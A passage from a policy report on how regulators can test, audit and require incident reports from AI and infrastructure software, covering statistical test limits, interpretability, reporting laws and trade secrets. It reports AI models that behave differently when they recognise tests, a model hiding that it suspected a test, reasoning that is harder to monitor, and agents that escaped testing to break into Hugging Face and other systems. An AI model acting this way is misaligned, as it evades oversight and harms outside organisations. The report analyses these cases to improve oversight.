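| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests can't show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the examiner would need as many tests without a failure as the service has uses in three days. A single failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the bound from 30,000 failures a day to about 47,000.

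A regulator can use the formula in reverse to decide how many tests to demand. If a wrong answer delays a customer by a minute, 10,000 tests without an error may be plenty. If it triggers an irreversible payment, even a million may be too few, and the regulator would be wiser to require a human to approve large payments.

### Why systemic failures escape these tests

The bound assumes that the test questions resemble a random sample of what customers will ask, and that the system behaves the same way in testing as in real use. But models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and operators can prepare for an audit. Even if neither happens, the bound can be badly misleading about systemic risk, because customers ask questions in a crisis that they don't ask on ordinary days.

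Suppose a system gets one question in 100,000 wrong on ordinary days, but one day in 1,000 brings a crisis in which it gets 20% wrong. At 100 million uses a day, it fails 1,000 times on an ordinary day and 20 million times on the day of the crisis. An examiner who tests 10,000 questions from ordinary days has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would then put the upper bound at 30,000 failures a day. The system's long-run average, about 21,000 failures a day, is within that bound, but 20 million wrong answers in one day can do much more damage than the same number spread over three years.

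Drawing the 10,000 questions evenly from all 1,000 days would hardly help. The examiner would expect only about ten crisis questions and about two failures overall, which would look like an excellent result. An examiner who instead asked 100 questions resembling the crisis would expect 20 failures and almost certainly see some.

These tests are limited because someone has to imagine each crisis first. CrowdStrike's automated tests found no problem because none of them resembled the rule that later crashed the machines. Regulators can take scenarios from past crises, near misses at other firms and the stress tests that banks already run. They should also keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly.

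Attackers create a similar problem, because they don't pick questions at random either. They look for one input that makes the model fail, then use it against every organisation with the same model. A failure rate of one in a billion on ordinary questions doesn't protect those organisations once someone has found and shared such an input. Casper and colleagues make the general point that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

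Regulators can also test directly for shared errors with only black-box access. For example, a regulator could run the applications for 10,000 past loans with known outcomes through two banks' lending models. Suppose each model misjudges 500, or 5%. If their errors were unrelated, both models would misjudge about 25 of the same applications, since 5% of 5% is 0.25%. If the overlap is 300, the banks will often make the same mistakes, whether or not they share a vendor.

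Some overlap is expected because some borrowers would mislead any lender. Regulators could allow for this by giving the same applications to experienced loan officers, or to older models that the banks built separately. They should also repeat the comparison with applications from a recession, because models that differ in ordinary times may still fail together in a crisis. This would give authorities a direct measure of correlated behaviour, which the Financial Stability Board says they lack. A supervisor with authority over all the banks could run the test, but no single bank could, because it would need its competitors' models.

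### What explanations and interpretability can tell a regulator

Even a well-designed test shows only what a system did. An examiner who also knew why could better predict how it would behave in untested conditions. The simplest explanation methods work from outside the system, by changing one part of the input and watching the output. If a lending model refuses an applicant who earns 30,000 but accepts an otherwise identical one who earns 34,000, income evidently made the difference in that case. Casper and colleagues warn that many such methods are misleading because they don't reliably identify which features cause a decision. A language model's own account of its reasoning is no more reliable.

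Interpretability research looks inside the model instead. One of its basic tools is a probe, a small program used to try to read a particular fact from the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users by adapting its answers to their politics. An examiner with black-box access can only compare the chatbot's answers to conservative and liberal users, while one with white-box access can train a probe to tell from its internal activity which kind of user the chatbot is talking to. If no probe can do this, the chatbot probably isn't adapting its answers to users' politics, even in conversations that nobody has tested.

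Probes are easy to overinterpret. If a probe can read an applicant's ethnicity from a lending model's internal activity, the model may still not use that information. If the probe finds nothing, the information may be absent or in a form the probe can't read.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that produces text people can read. The tool uses two copies of a language model, trained together. One copy turns a snapshot of the original model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other attempts to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry much of the information in the snapshot.

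The Anthropic researchers used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A regulator who knows this can give less weight to the scores from those tests. But the training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy, and doesn't directly reward them for being true. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods, and a regulator should require the same.

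Examiners can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This is an easier source of evidence than these tools, but it may be getting worse as the tools arrive. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute expects that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and its *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

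Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but Lindsey explains that it now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring internal activity and finding out why a model misbehaved. Anthropic already uses such monitoring on its own models, but the team doesn't consider it reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains. A law that required developers to explain fully how their models reach decisions would therefore demand something that two of the best-equipped teams in the field no longer treat as a near-term goal.

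Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. They found that short descriptions can capture what a neuron does and predict when it will be active, although many in the field consider neurons too tangled to study one by one. This is progress, but a model's decision involves a great many neurons at once, and describing each one falls far short of explaining why a bank's model refused a loan.

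For now, regulators can use interpretability to decide what to test next and to investigate failures. They shouldn't accept a failure to find problems with these tools as proof that a model is safe, especially when the developer built the tools and ran them on its own model. To check such a claim, an authority needs white-box access and staff who know the methods. Staff can practise on several popular open models, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published versions of their tool, along with their code.

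Interpretability may also help with models that change often. The post *on optimism for interpretability*, by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, describes comparing a model's internals before and after an update, much as programmers compare two versions of a file. This can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for. A regulator could require such a comparison before each update to a model that many banks share, then focus extra tests on what changed. No one has shown that the method catches every important change, so the examiner would still have to repeat the crisis scenarios each time.

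## Requiring reports of incidents

An incident report is a notice to an authority that a system has failed, caused harm or let in an intruder. A duty to report incidents covers failures that nobody foresaw, whereas a regulator can test only for those that somebody has imagined. Before the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, no regulator would have thought to ask the company about the 21st field of a rule file, but a bank whose machines had crashed could report the time of the crash and the product they were running without knowing that the field existed.

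Reports from many firms can also point to a shared cause. Suppose a bank's fraud filter blocks legitimate payments for an afternoon. The bank will probably suspect its own settings. But if nine other banks report the same problem and all ten name the same AI model and version, the authority can ask the developer what it changed that morning. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns high-risk AI systems, lists early warning of harmful patterns as one purpose of reporting.

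### Designing the duty

A reporting system can help an industry learn from its failures or hold companies to account for them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and finds that few systems do both, because people tend not to report incidents when they expect a fine. The paper suggests that a government with both aims may need separate systems.

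The trigger, the event that makes a report compulsory, is the hardest part to draft. A law can require a report once someone suffers harm or once disruption reaches a measurable level. It can also cover near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't.

Deadlines are difficult because companies rarely know the cause of a failure on the first day. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that a deadline which assumes a finished analysis will produce unreliable reports. That is a good reason to allow more time for the analysis, but not for the first notice. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare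 statistics portal. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before it finished investigating.

OpenAI sent that notice to a general public inbox. A law should name an office to receive reports, with staff who can act on urgent ones at any hour. The office should also accept reports from customers and outside researchers, who may notice a failure that the vendor has missed or kept quiet about. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation authorities hear of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

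A useful first notice would give the product and version, when the failure began, roughly how many customers it affected and what the company has done to stop it. The final report can add the cause, the repairs and any warnings the company had beforehand. If companies used the supplier codes from DORA's registers in these reports, a financial authority could quickly look up which other firms depend on the failed product.

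### Triggers and deadlines in five laws

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | First deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | A "serious incident", which the Act defines by the harm it causes | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025; AI Office can enforce since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state Office of Emergency Services | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Applies since January 2026 |
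| DORA | Financial firms, to their supervisor | An incident that affects critical services and crosses set thresholds | 4 hours after the firm classes it as major, and at most 24 hours after noticing it | Applies since January 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected hardware, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours | Reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 |
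| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Critical-infrastructure organisations, to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Passed in 2022; binds companies only once CISA's final rule takes effect |

CISA missed the October 2025 deadline Congress set for its incident reporting rule and moved its target to May 2026. Starting in 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports of frontier AI incidents within 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta say both states use essentially California's definition of an incident.

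Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Code of Practice sets firmer deadlines for the developers that sign it. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten or fifteen for other harms.

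DORA has the most precise trigger. An incident must be reported if it affects a critical service and either involves malicious access that could lead to data loss or crosses at least two thresholds. The thresholds include more than two hours of downtime in a critical function and an effect on more than 10% of the service's customers. Suppose a faulty security update stops a bank's payment service for three hours and locks out 15% of its customers. The bank can tell from its own monitoring that it must report this, without first working out who was at fault.

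Suppose a shared AI model fails at ten banks for 90 minutes and affects 8% of the customers at each. If the incident crosses no other threshold, none of the banks has to report it, although together they may have far more affected customers than the bank in the previous example. DORA does require each firm to add up its own small incidents if they recur within six months and have the same apparent cause, but not to include those at its competitors. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites this requirement as a precedent for AI rules. A drafter could close the gap by requiring the supplier to report too, based on the total number of customers affected across all the firms it serves.

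Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act depends less on harm. The law counts an incident as severe if it is capable of weakening a product's protection of important data or functions, so a maker can't wait to see whether anyone suffers a loss before reporting it.

### Two incidents at OpenAI

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in internal testing at the time. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the main driver of the break-in was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

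*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 has one reporting trigger that requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception also shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and does not occur in a test designed to provoke it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now says it was a mistake to settle for the narrower law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier, broader bill.

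OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, because nobody was killed or injured, critical infrastructure kept running, and there was no breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI had a further reason to report because it had signed the Code of Practice. A developer that hasn't signed could rely on the narrower reading.

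The other three laws generally place the duty on someone other than the developer of the intruding model. DORA would require a bank to report the incident only if its own critical services suffered, and the American act covers organisations that are attacked. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties had not begun in July. They now require the maker of a flawed product to report exploitation by a "malicious actor", but it is unclear whether an AI model under test is one. Fischer and Presta describe a similar difficulty with the main American hacking law, which requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access.

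A second incident involved RubyGems, a public registry where programmers download components written in the Ruby language. Independent security researchers revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The researchers say the agents tried, among other things, to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

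Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the AI Act required a report on the RubyGems incident. Euractiv is more cautious and says the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Euractiv's reading seems better, because if OpenAI's account is right, it is hard to see which of the four kinds of harm occurred. But under that reading, the company that ran the agents also makes the first judgement about whether they did anything reportable, and the public learned of this incident only because outsiders investigated.

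Outsiders can't always tell whether a company has filed a report. In another incident, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as a discussion forum. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says the Commission confirmed receiving a report about it. Ten days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Euractiv is probably the better source, since Hennis writes for a training company and Euractiv had been questioning the Commission directly. The AI Office could prevent such confusion by publishing the date and subject of each report, even if it keeps the contents confidential.

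Hugging Face and RubyGems distribute files that other organisations build into their own products. An intruder who altered those files could reach many companies at once, as the attackers who tampered with SolarWinds' product did. A regulator concerned with systemic risk would therefore want to hear about unauthorised access to either platform before anyone knows what harm it did. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act makes the duty to report an incident depend on how many organisations rely on the target.

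### The exemption for research before release

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. In Euronews's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays his comments and an unnamed Commission official's reply that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

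The Commission also told Soares that developers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. This argument is good for a model that the developer later releases, but weaker for one that never leaves the company, because the Act's duties apply to models on the market. Constantin (2026) warns in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach.

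*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), an Apollo Research paper that predates the incident, argues that the Act covers models that a developer's own staff use in their work, unless the developer built and uses them solely for scientific research. Testing a model before such use arguably falls outside the Act. On this reading, whether the Act covered OpenAI's research model may depend on what else the company was using it for in July, and OpenAI holds that information.

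The Commission's position produces a sensible result, since Hugging Face's customers were affected in the same way whether or not OpenAI had released the model. But Scannell's reading of the exemption is more natural, because the exemption depends on whether the developer has released a model and doesn't mention the effects of a test that goes wrong. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but by that the Act seems to mean planned trials rather than escapes. Lawmakers could settle the matter by exempting a test only while its effects stay within the systems of the developer and of partners who have agreed to take part.

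### A trigger that needs neither injury nor release

Drafters could require a report whenever an AI model, released or not, gains access to someone else's system without permission. This rule would have required a report of the Hugging Face incident on the day OpenAI discovered it. It would also have covered the RubyGems incident if the researchers are right, but perhaps not if OpenAI is, since anyone may read public information. Drafters could cover that case too by requiring a report of any contact with an outside system that the rules of the test did not allow. Misbehavior inside a sealed test would still not have to be reported.

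Makers of infrastructure software need a different trigger for reporting, because their worst failures may not involve an intruder. One option is to require vendors to report whenever they withdraw or reverse an update because it has disrupted customers' systems. CrowdStrike would have had to report as soon as it withdrew its faulty file, long before anyone had counted the crashed machines. A vendor might be tempted to delay the withdrawal to avoid reporting, but the continuing crashes would usually hurt it more than the report would.

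### Near misses

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face incident. Sabin reports that an internal team had seen an agent go online without permission about a month before a security alert on 27 June. Staff who looked into the alert decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

A duty to report near misses might have brought those signals to people outside the company. A regulator who heard about the first one could have asked other developers to check their tests. In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. An earlier report may well not have prevented anything, since OpenAI's own staff saw the June alert and carried on.

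Near misses are also useful because there are more of them. Suppose an industry has one harmful incident and 30 near misses in an average year, and the underlying danger then doubles. If incidents are independent, their number in a year follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k incidents) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

If harmful incidents average one per year, the probability of two or more in a year is 26%. If the average doubles to two, that probability is 59%, so a year with two incidents is weak evidence that anything has changed. If the average number of near misses also doubles, from 30 per year to 60, the probability of seeing 45 or more in a year rises from 0.6% to about 98%. A regulator who counts near misses would probably notice the change within a year, while one who counts only harmful incidents could take many years.

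The calculation assumes that companies report near misses equally well in both years. A rise in reports could also mean that companies have become more honest or installed better monitoring. A regulator should therefore ask how each company detects near misses and avoid ranking companies by how many they report.

Few rules on AI require reports of near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds no instrument with a binding duty to report them. It does cite South Korean guidance under which financial firms report to the supervisor even if they are only concerned that an incident may occur. Hennis points out that the EU's AI Act never mentions near misses but the Code of Practice does. Signatories must reassess their safety frameworks if near misses suggest that risks are no longer acceptable, but they don't have to report each one to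 the AI Office. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers report near misses voluntarily.

### The case against low thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad definitions will bring in so many reports that authorities miss the important ones. It would leave near misses to voluntary channels, such as the agreement under which its members have shared information about certain risks since March 2025. Its members have an interest in narrow definitions because they are the companies that would have to report, but their concern is valid. Suppose a low threshold produces 20,000 reports a year, of which 20 describe serious dangers. If each report takes an hour to read, an authority would need 12 or 13 full-time analysts to read them all once, and they would read 999 other reports for each serious one.

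Aviation shows that a well-run office can handle large numbers of incident reports. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others for the aviation regulator. It now receives around 100,000 a year. NASA's analysts remove names before sharing what they learn, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. An AI regulator could limit the burden by requiring immediate notice only when a model reaches someone else's system, and collecting other near misses in a short standard form every three months.

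Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, in a case that OpenAI calls completely without merit, and Alabama's attorney general has sent the company a subpoena. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or lawsuits. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That statement offers little protection, because a plaintiff could still use the facts in the report.

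The American act on critical infrastructure offers stronger protection. Courts may not admit the reports as evidence, and regulators may not base a penalty solely on information learned from one. Regulators can still punish the conduct if they establish the facts another way. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by the think tank IAPS, proposes similar legal protection for AI developers. India's guidelines go further by removing any threat of penalty for reports to a national AI incident database.

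Legal protection for companies that report incidents should cover only the report, leaving them liable for the incident. Otherwise a vendor whose update stopped a hospital's computers could escape a lawsuit by reporting it. The law could also withdraw the protection if a report is late or false, to discourage companies from waiting to see whether outsiders find out.

### Models that developers use internally

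Developers may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. SB 53 already covers some internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the risks, and a company that reports an incident must say whether the incident involved internal use. But companies only have to report incidents that meet SB 53's high threshold.

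GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of the most serious cases and specify which records developers must keep. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, another IAPS proposal, would have developers write a risk report each time they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, explaining why that use is safe. Regulators would receive sensitive details, such as signs of insider threats, in confidence. A third proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

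Requiring reports of incidents inside a laboratory is difficult mainly because developers often try to make their models misbehave when testing them. A law that required a report each time they succeeded would penalize thorough testing and flood the regulator with reports. GovAI's proposal therefore needs a careful definition of a near miss. Developers could keep their own records of escape attempts that the test environment blocked as planned, but they should tell the regulator about an escape that staff discovered by luck.

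GovAI also wants more reliable ways to tell whose AI agent did something. The owner of a platform like RubyGems can see unusual activity in its logs but may not know which company's agent caused it. If agents carried an identifier that the platform could check, its owner could alert the developer and the regulator the same day. An agent that has escaped its test might not show the identifier, so the developer would still need to keep its own record of what each agent did.

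## Trade secrets and other legal limits on disclosure

An owner that doesn't want to hand over its code, test results or incident records can usually find a legal reason to refuse. It may say the information is a trade secret, that attackers could use it, or that a contract forbids disclosure. A foreign owner may say a trade agreement bars the government from asking. In the United States, an owner may also say the Constitution protects it from being forced to speak. Most of these reasons are much stronger against publication than against showing the information to a regulator in confidence.

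### What counts as a trade secret

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if people who work with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily get it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. American federal law uses much the same test. Protection has no fixed term, but it ends once the information becomes public.

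Owners of AI systems have good reasons to rely on trade secrecy. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, explains that patents and copyright fit AI poorly, partly because it is hard to prove that a system is new or inventive enough to patent. But while a patent holder can publish its invention and still sue anyone who copies it, a company that sues over a leaked secret can't stop its competitors from knowing it.

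One argument for disclosure to regulators is that trade secret law protects companies from competitors, not from regulators. The EU Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place any EU or national rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to authorities in the public interest. Söderlund adds that companies also use secrecy to hide unrepresentative data, programming faults and personal information they had no right to collect.

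The test also covers less than owners tend to claim. CrowdStrike's detection rules would probably pass it, because a rival could copy them. The fact that CrowdStrike sent those rules to every customer at once is less likely to pass, since hiding it would mainly have avoided alarming customers. A drafter can avoid this argument by requiring owners to give the regulator their test results, known faults and release procedures whether or not these are trade secrets.

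Courts may also reject a trade secret claim that is too vague. Elon Musk's xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and argued that the law would expose its trade secrets. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI hadn't described its own secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by the advocacy group CAIDP, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply. That weakens the argument that a summary reveals much.

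Owners of trade secrets in the United States can also argue that forced disclosure takes their property, for which the Constitution requires the government to pay. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets, in that case safety data on pesticides. The government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential, but not for data Monsanto had submitted knowing the government might disclose it. Drafters should therefore state from the start what the regulator may publish, and should not promise more secrecy than the regulator will provide.

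### Three rulings on secret algorithms

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a secret algorithm in sentencing. The judge who sentenced Loomis to six years in prison had cited a report from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit further crimes, which rated him as high risk. The developer called the algorithm a trade secret and would not disclose it, and had not designed the program for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

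Loomis argued that he could not challenge the validity of a tool whose workings he could not see, and that this violated his right to due process. The court disagreed, 7–0, because the sentencing judge had also relied on other, independent factors, as the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) adds that the scores must now come with warnings, including one that the company has withheld how it calculates them. That warning may make a judge more careful, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a particular score is wrong. The court's reasoning also fits poorly with automated systems that refuse a loan or block a payment without considering any independent factors.

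In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), New Jersey's Appellate Division ruled for disclosure. Jersey City police had seen two men fire into a group of people, killing one. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors turned to a private company, Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, estimates how much more likely the DNA data would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person had. The results linked Pickett to the gun and the mask.

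Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code before a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough to use as evidence. No independent study had checked whether the code correctly implemented the program's mathematical method. The court wrote that "hiding the source code is not the answer" and ordered access under a protective order, which forbids those who see the code from passing it on. The order had to carry penalties for violations, and Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey appellate court holds defendant entitled to source code* lists suspension of licences and criminal contempt among the possible sanctions. The defence was also entitled to test records, bug reports and change logs.

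The court pointed out that earlier reviews had found serious errors. New Jersey's highest court had ordered the maker of a breathalyzer to disclose its code, and reviewers found significant mistakes in it. A 2017 review showed that DNA software New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions did not work as intended. The court also cited coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, but STRmix (2021) responded that some briefs in the case had given incorrect information about its product.

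A defendant in New Jersey must first show a "particularized need" for the code. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, how the court can protect the owner's secrets, and any other relevant facts. This test is sensible for a trial but would be bad for a regulator of infrastructure software, who usually can't show a particular need for a file before knowing that it contains a fault.

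In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Citing trade secrecy, the agency told her little about how it had reached this result. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good.

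The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had applied to her data. The agency did not have to give her the algorithm, and a complex formula alone would not have been clear enough. It might be enough to tell her how different data about her would have changed the result. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, but the court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

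The EU court's approach is the most useful of the three for oversight, because the owner of a trade secret no longer decides whether its own claim to secrecy is valid. But the ruling interprets a right people have over their personal data, so a hospital whose computers crash after a faulty update can't use it to see the vendor's test records.

### Qualified transparency and the EU AI Act

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed "qualified transparency", in which companies disclose their secrets to an oversight body required to keep them confidential. Söderlund argues that this works only if the body is independent, has technical and legal expertise, and can impose sanctions.

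Söderlund finds that the AI Act largely follows this model. The Act requires companies to give authorities the information they need to check compliance, whether or not it is a trade secret. Article 78 requires everyone involved in enforcement to protect trade secrets, including source code. Access to information varies between bodies.

| Body | What it can see | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities | Documentation of high-risk systems, and the data used to train and test them | As a last resort |
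| Authorities that protect fundamental rights | Documentation of certain high-risk systems; they can request further tests | No |
| Notified bodies, which certify some products before sale | Documentation and data; the trained model's parameters if other checks are not enough | No |
| AI Office | Documentation of general-purpose models, and further information it needs | When it evaluates a model |

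A national authority that wants the source code of a high-risk system must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and tests and audits based on the company's data and documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. This order makes sense for ordinary software, but for an AI model the weights usually matter more than the code, so a drafter should name both. The Act expressly mentions a trained model's parameters in its rules for notified bodies but not in the national authorities' source-code power, so those authorities would have to rely on their general power to demand technical information.

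Söderlund suggests that the Act will also reduce what companies can claim as trade secrets, because information stops being secret once it is generally known. This seems right for methods that everyone adopts from a published standard, but less convincing for a company's own test results, which remain secret if the company shares them only with an authority that must keep them confidential.

The more serious weakness is that much depends on whether an authority decides to investigate. Once the relevant standards exist, companies will be able to assess most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which covers AI used in critical infrastructure, without an outside examination before sale. Söderlund notes that an outside body must assess medical software that makes recommendations or decisions, and asks whether some Annex III systems might be just as risky.

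Confidentiality also makes it hard for the public to judge the regulator. Söderlund cites Pasquale's example of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigated whether Google had manipulated search results to favour its own services. After a recommendation to sue, the FTC closed the investigation and published only a short statement. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the evidence was weak or whether politically appointed commissioners had overruled a good case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion over similar allegations.

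A law can reduce this problem by requiring the regulator to publish its conclusions and reasons without revealing the secrets behind them. The AI Act's duty of confidence does not prevent authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. This is essential for shared software, because an authority that finds a dangerous fault in a model used by twenty banks must be able to warn all of them.

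### Security and the fight over trading firms' code

Some information helps attackers. If fraudsters learn that a bank examines only payments above €1,000, they will keep their payments below that amount. Source code can also reveal a flaw that an attacker would need months to find without it. Even giving a regulator a confidential copy is risky, because hackers may try to steal it. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and obtained company information before it was published.

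A regulator that collects every vendor's code creates a systemic risk. Suppose that each of 50 vendors has a 1% chance a year of having its code stolen, and that a regulator with copies from all 50 has the same chance of losing them all. If the thefts are independent, each vendor's annual risk rises from 1% to 1.99%, and there is a new 1% chance each year that thieves get all 50 vendors' code at once.

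The usual reply draws on a principle that cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, provided the key remains secret. Linux's code is public, and much of the internet runs on it. If a product is safe only while nobody reads its code, secrecy therefore only postpones the vendor's problem. This reply works less well for fraud filters and malware detectors, which depend partly on attackers not knowing their rules.

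Neither point justifies hiding everything from a regulator. A vendor can keep its detection rules and passwords secret while disclosing how it tests and releases updates. Inspectors can read code on the owner's premises, as experts did when they reviewed Toyota's code in a secure room, so the regulator never holds a copy. Owners sometimes overstate the danger. X withheld the weights in its ranking formula "for security reasons" in January 2026 and published them in August.

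Security concerns helped defeat one of the most ambitious attempts to give a regulator access to source code. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, proposed Regulation AT. It would have required firms that trade by algorithm to keep their source code in a repository and let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena. Trading firms objected that their code was their most valuable property, that a single leak could ruin them, and that the government had a poor record of protecting data. They also wanted to keep the subpoena process, which lets a firm challenge a demand in court.

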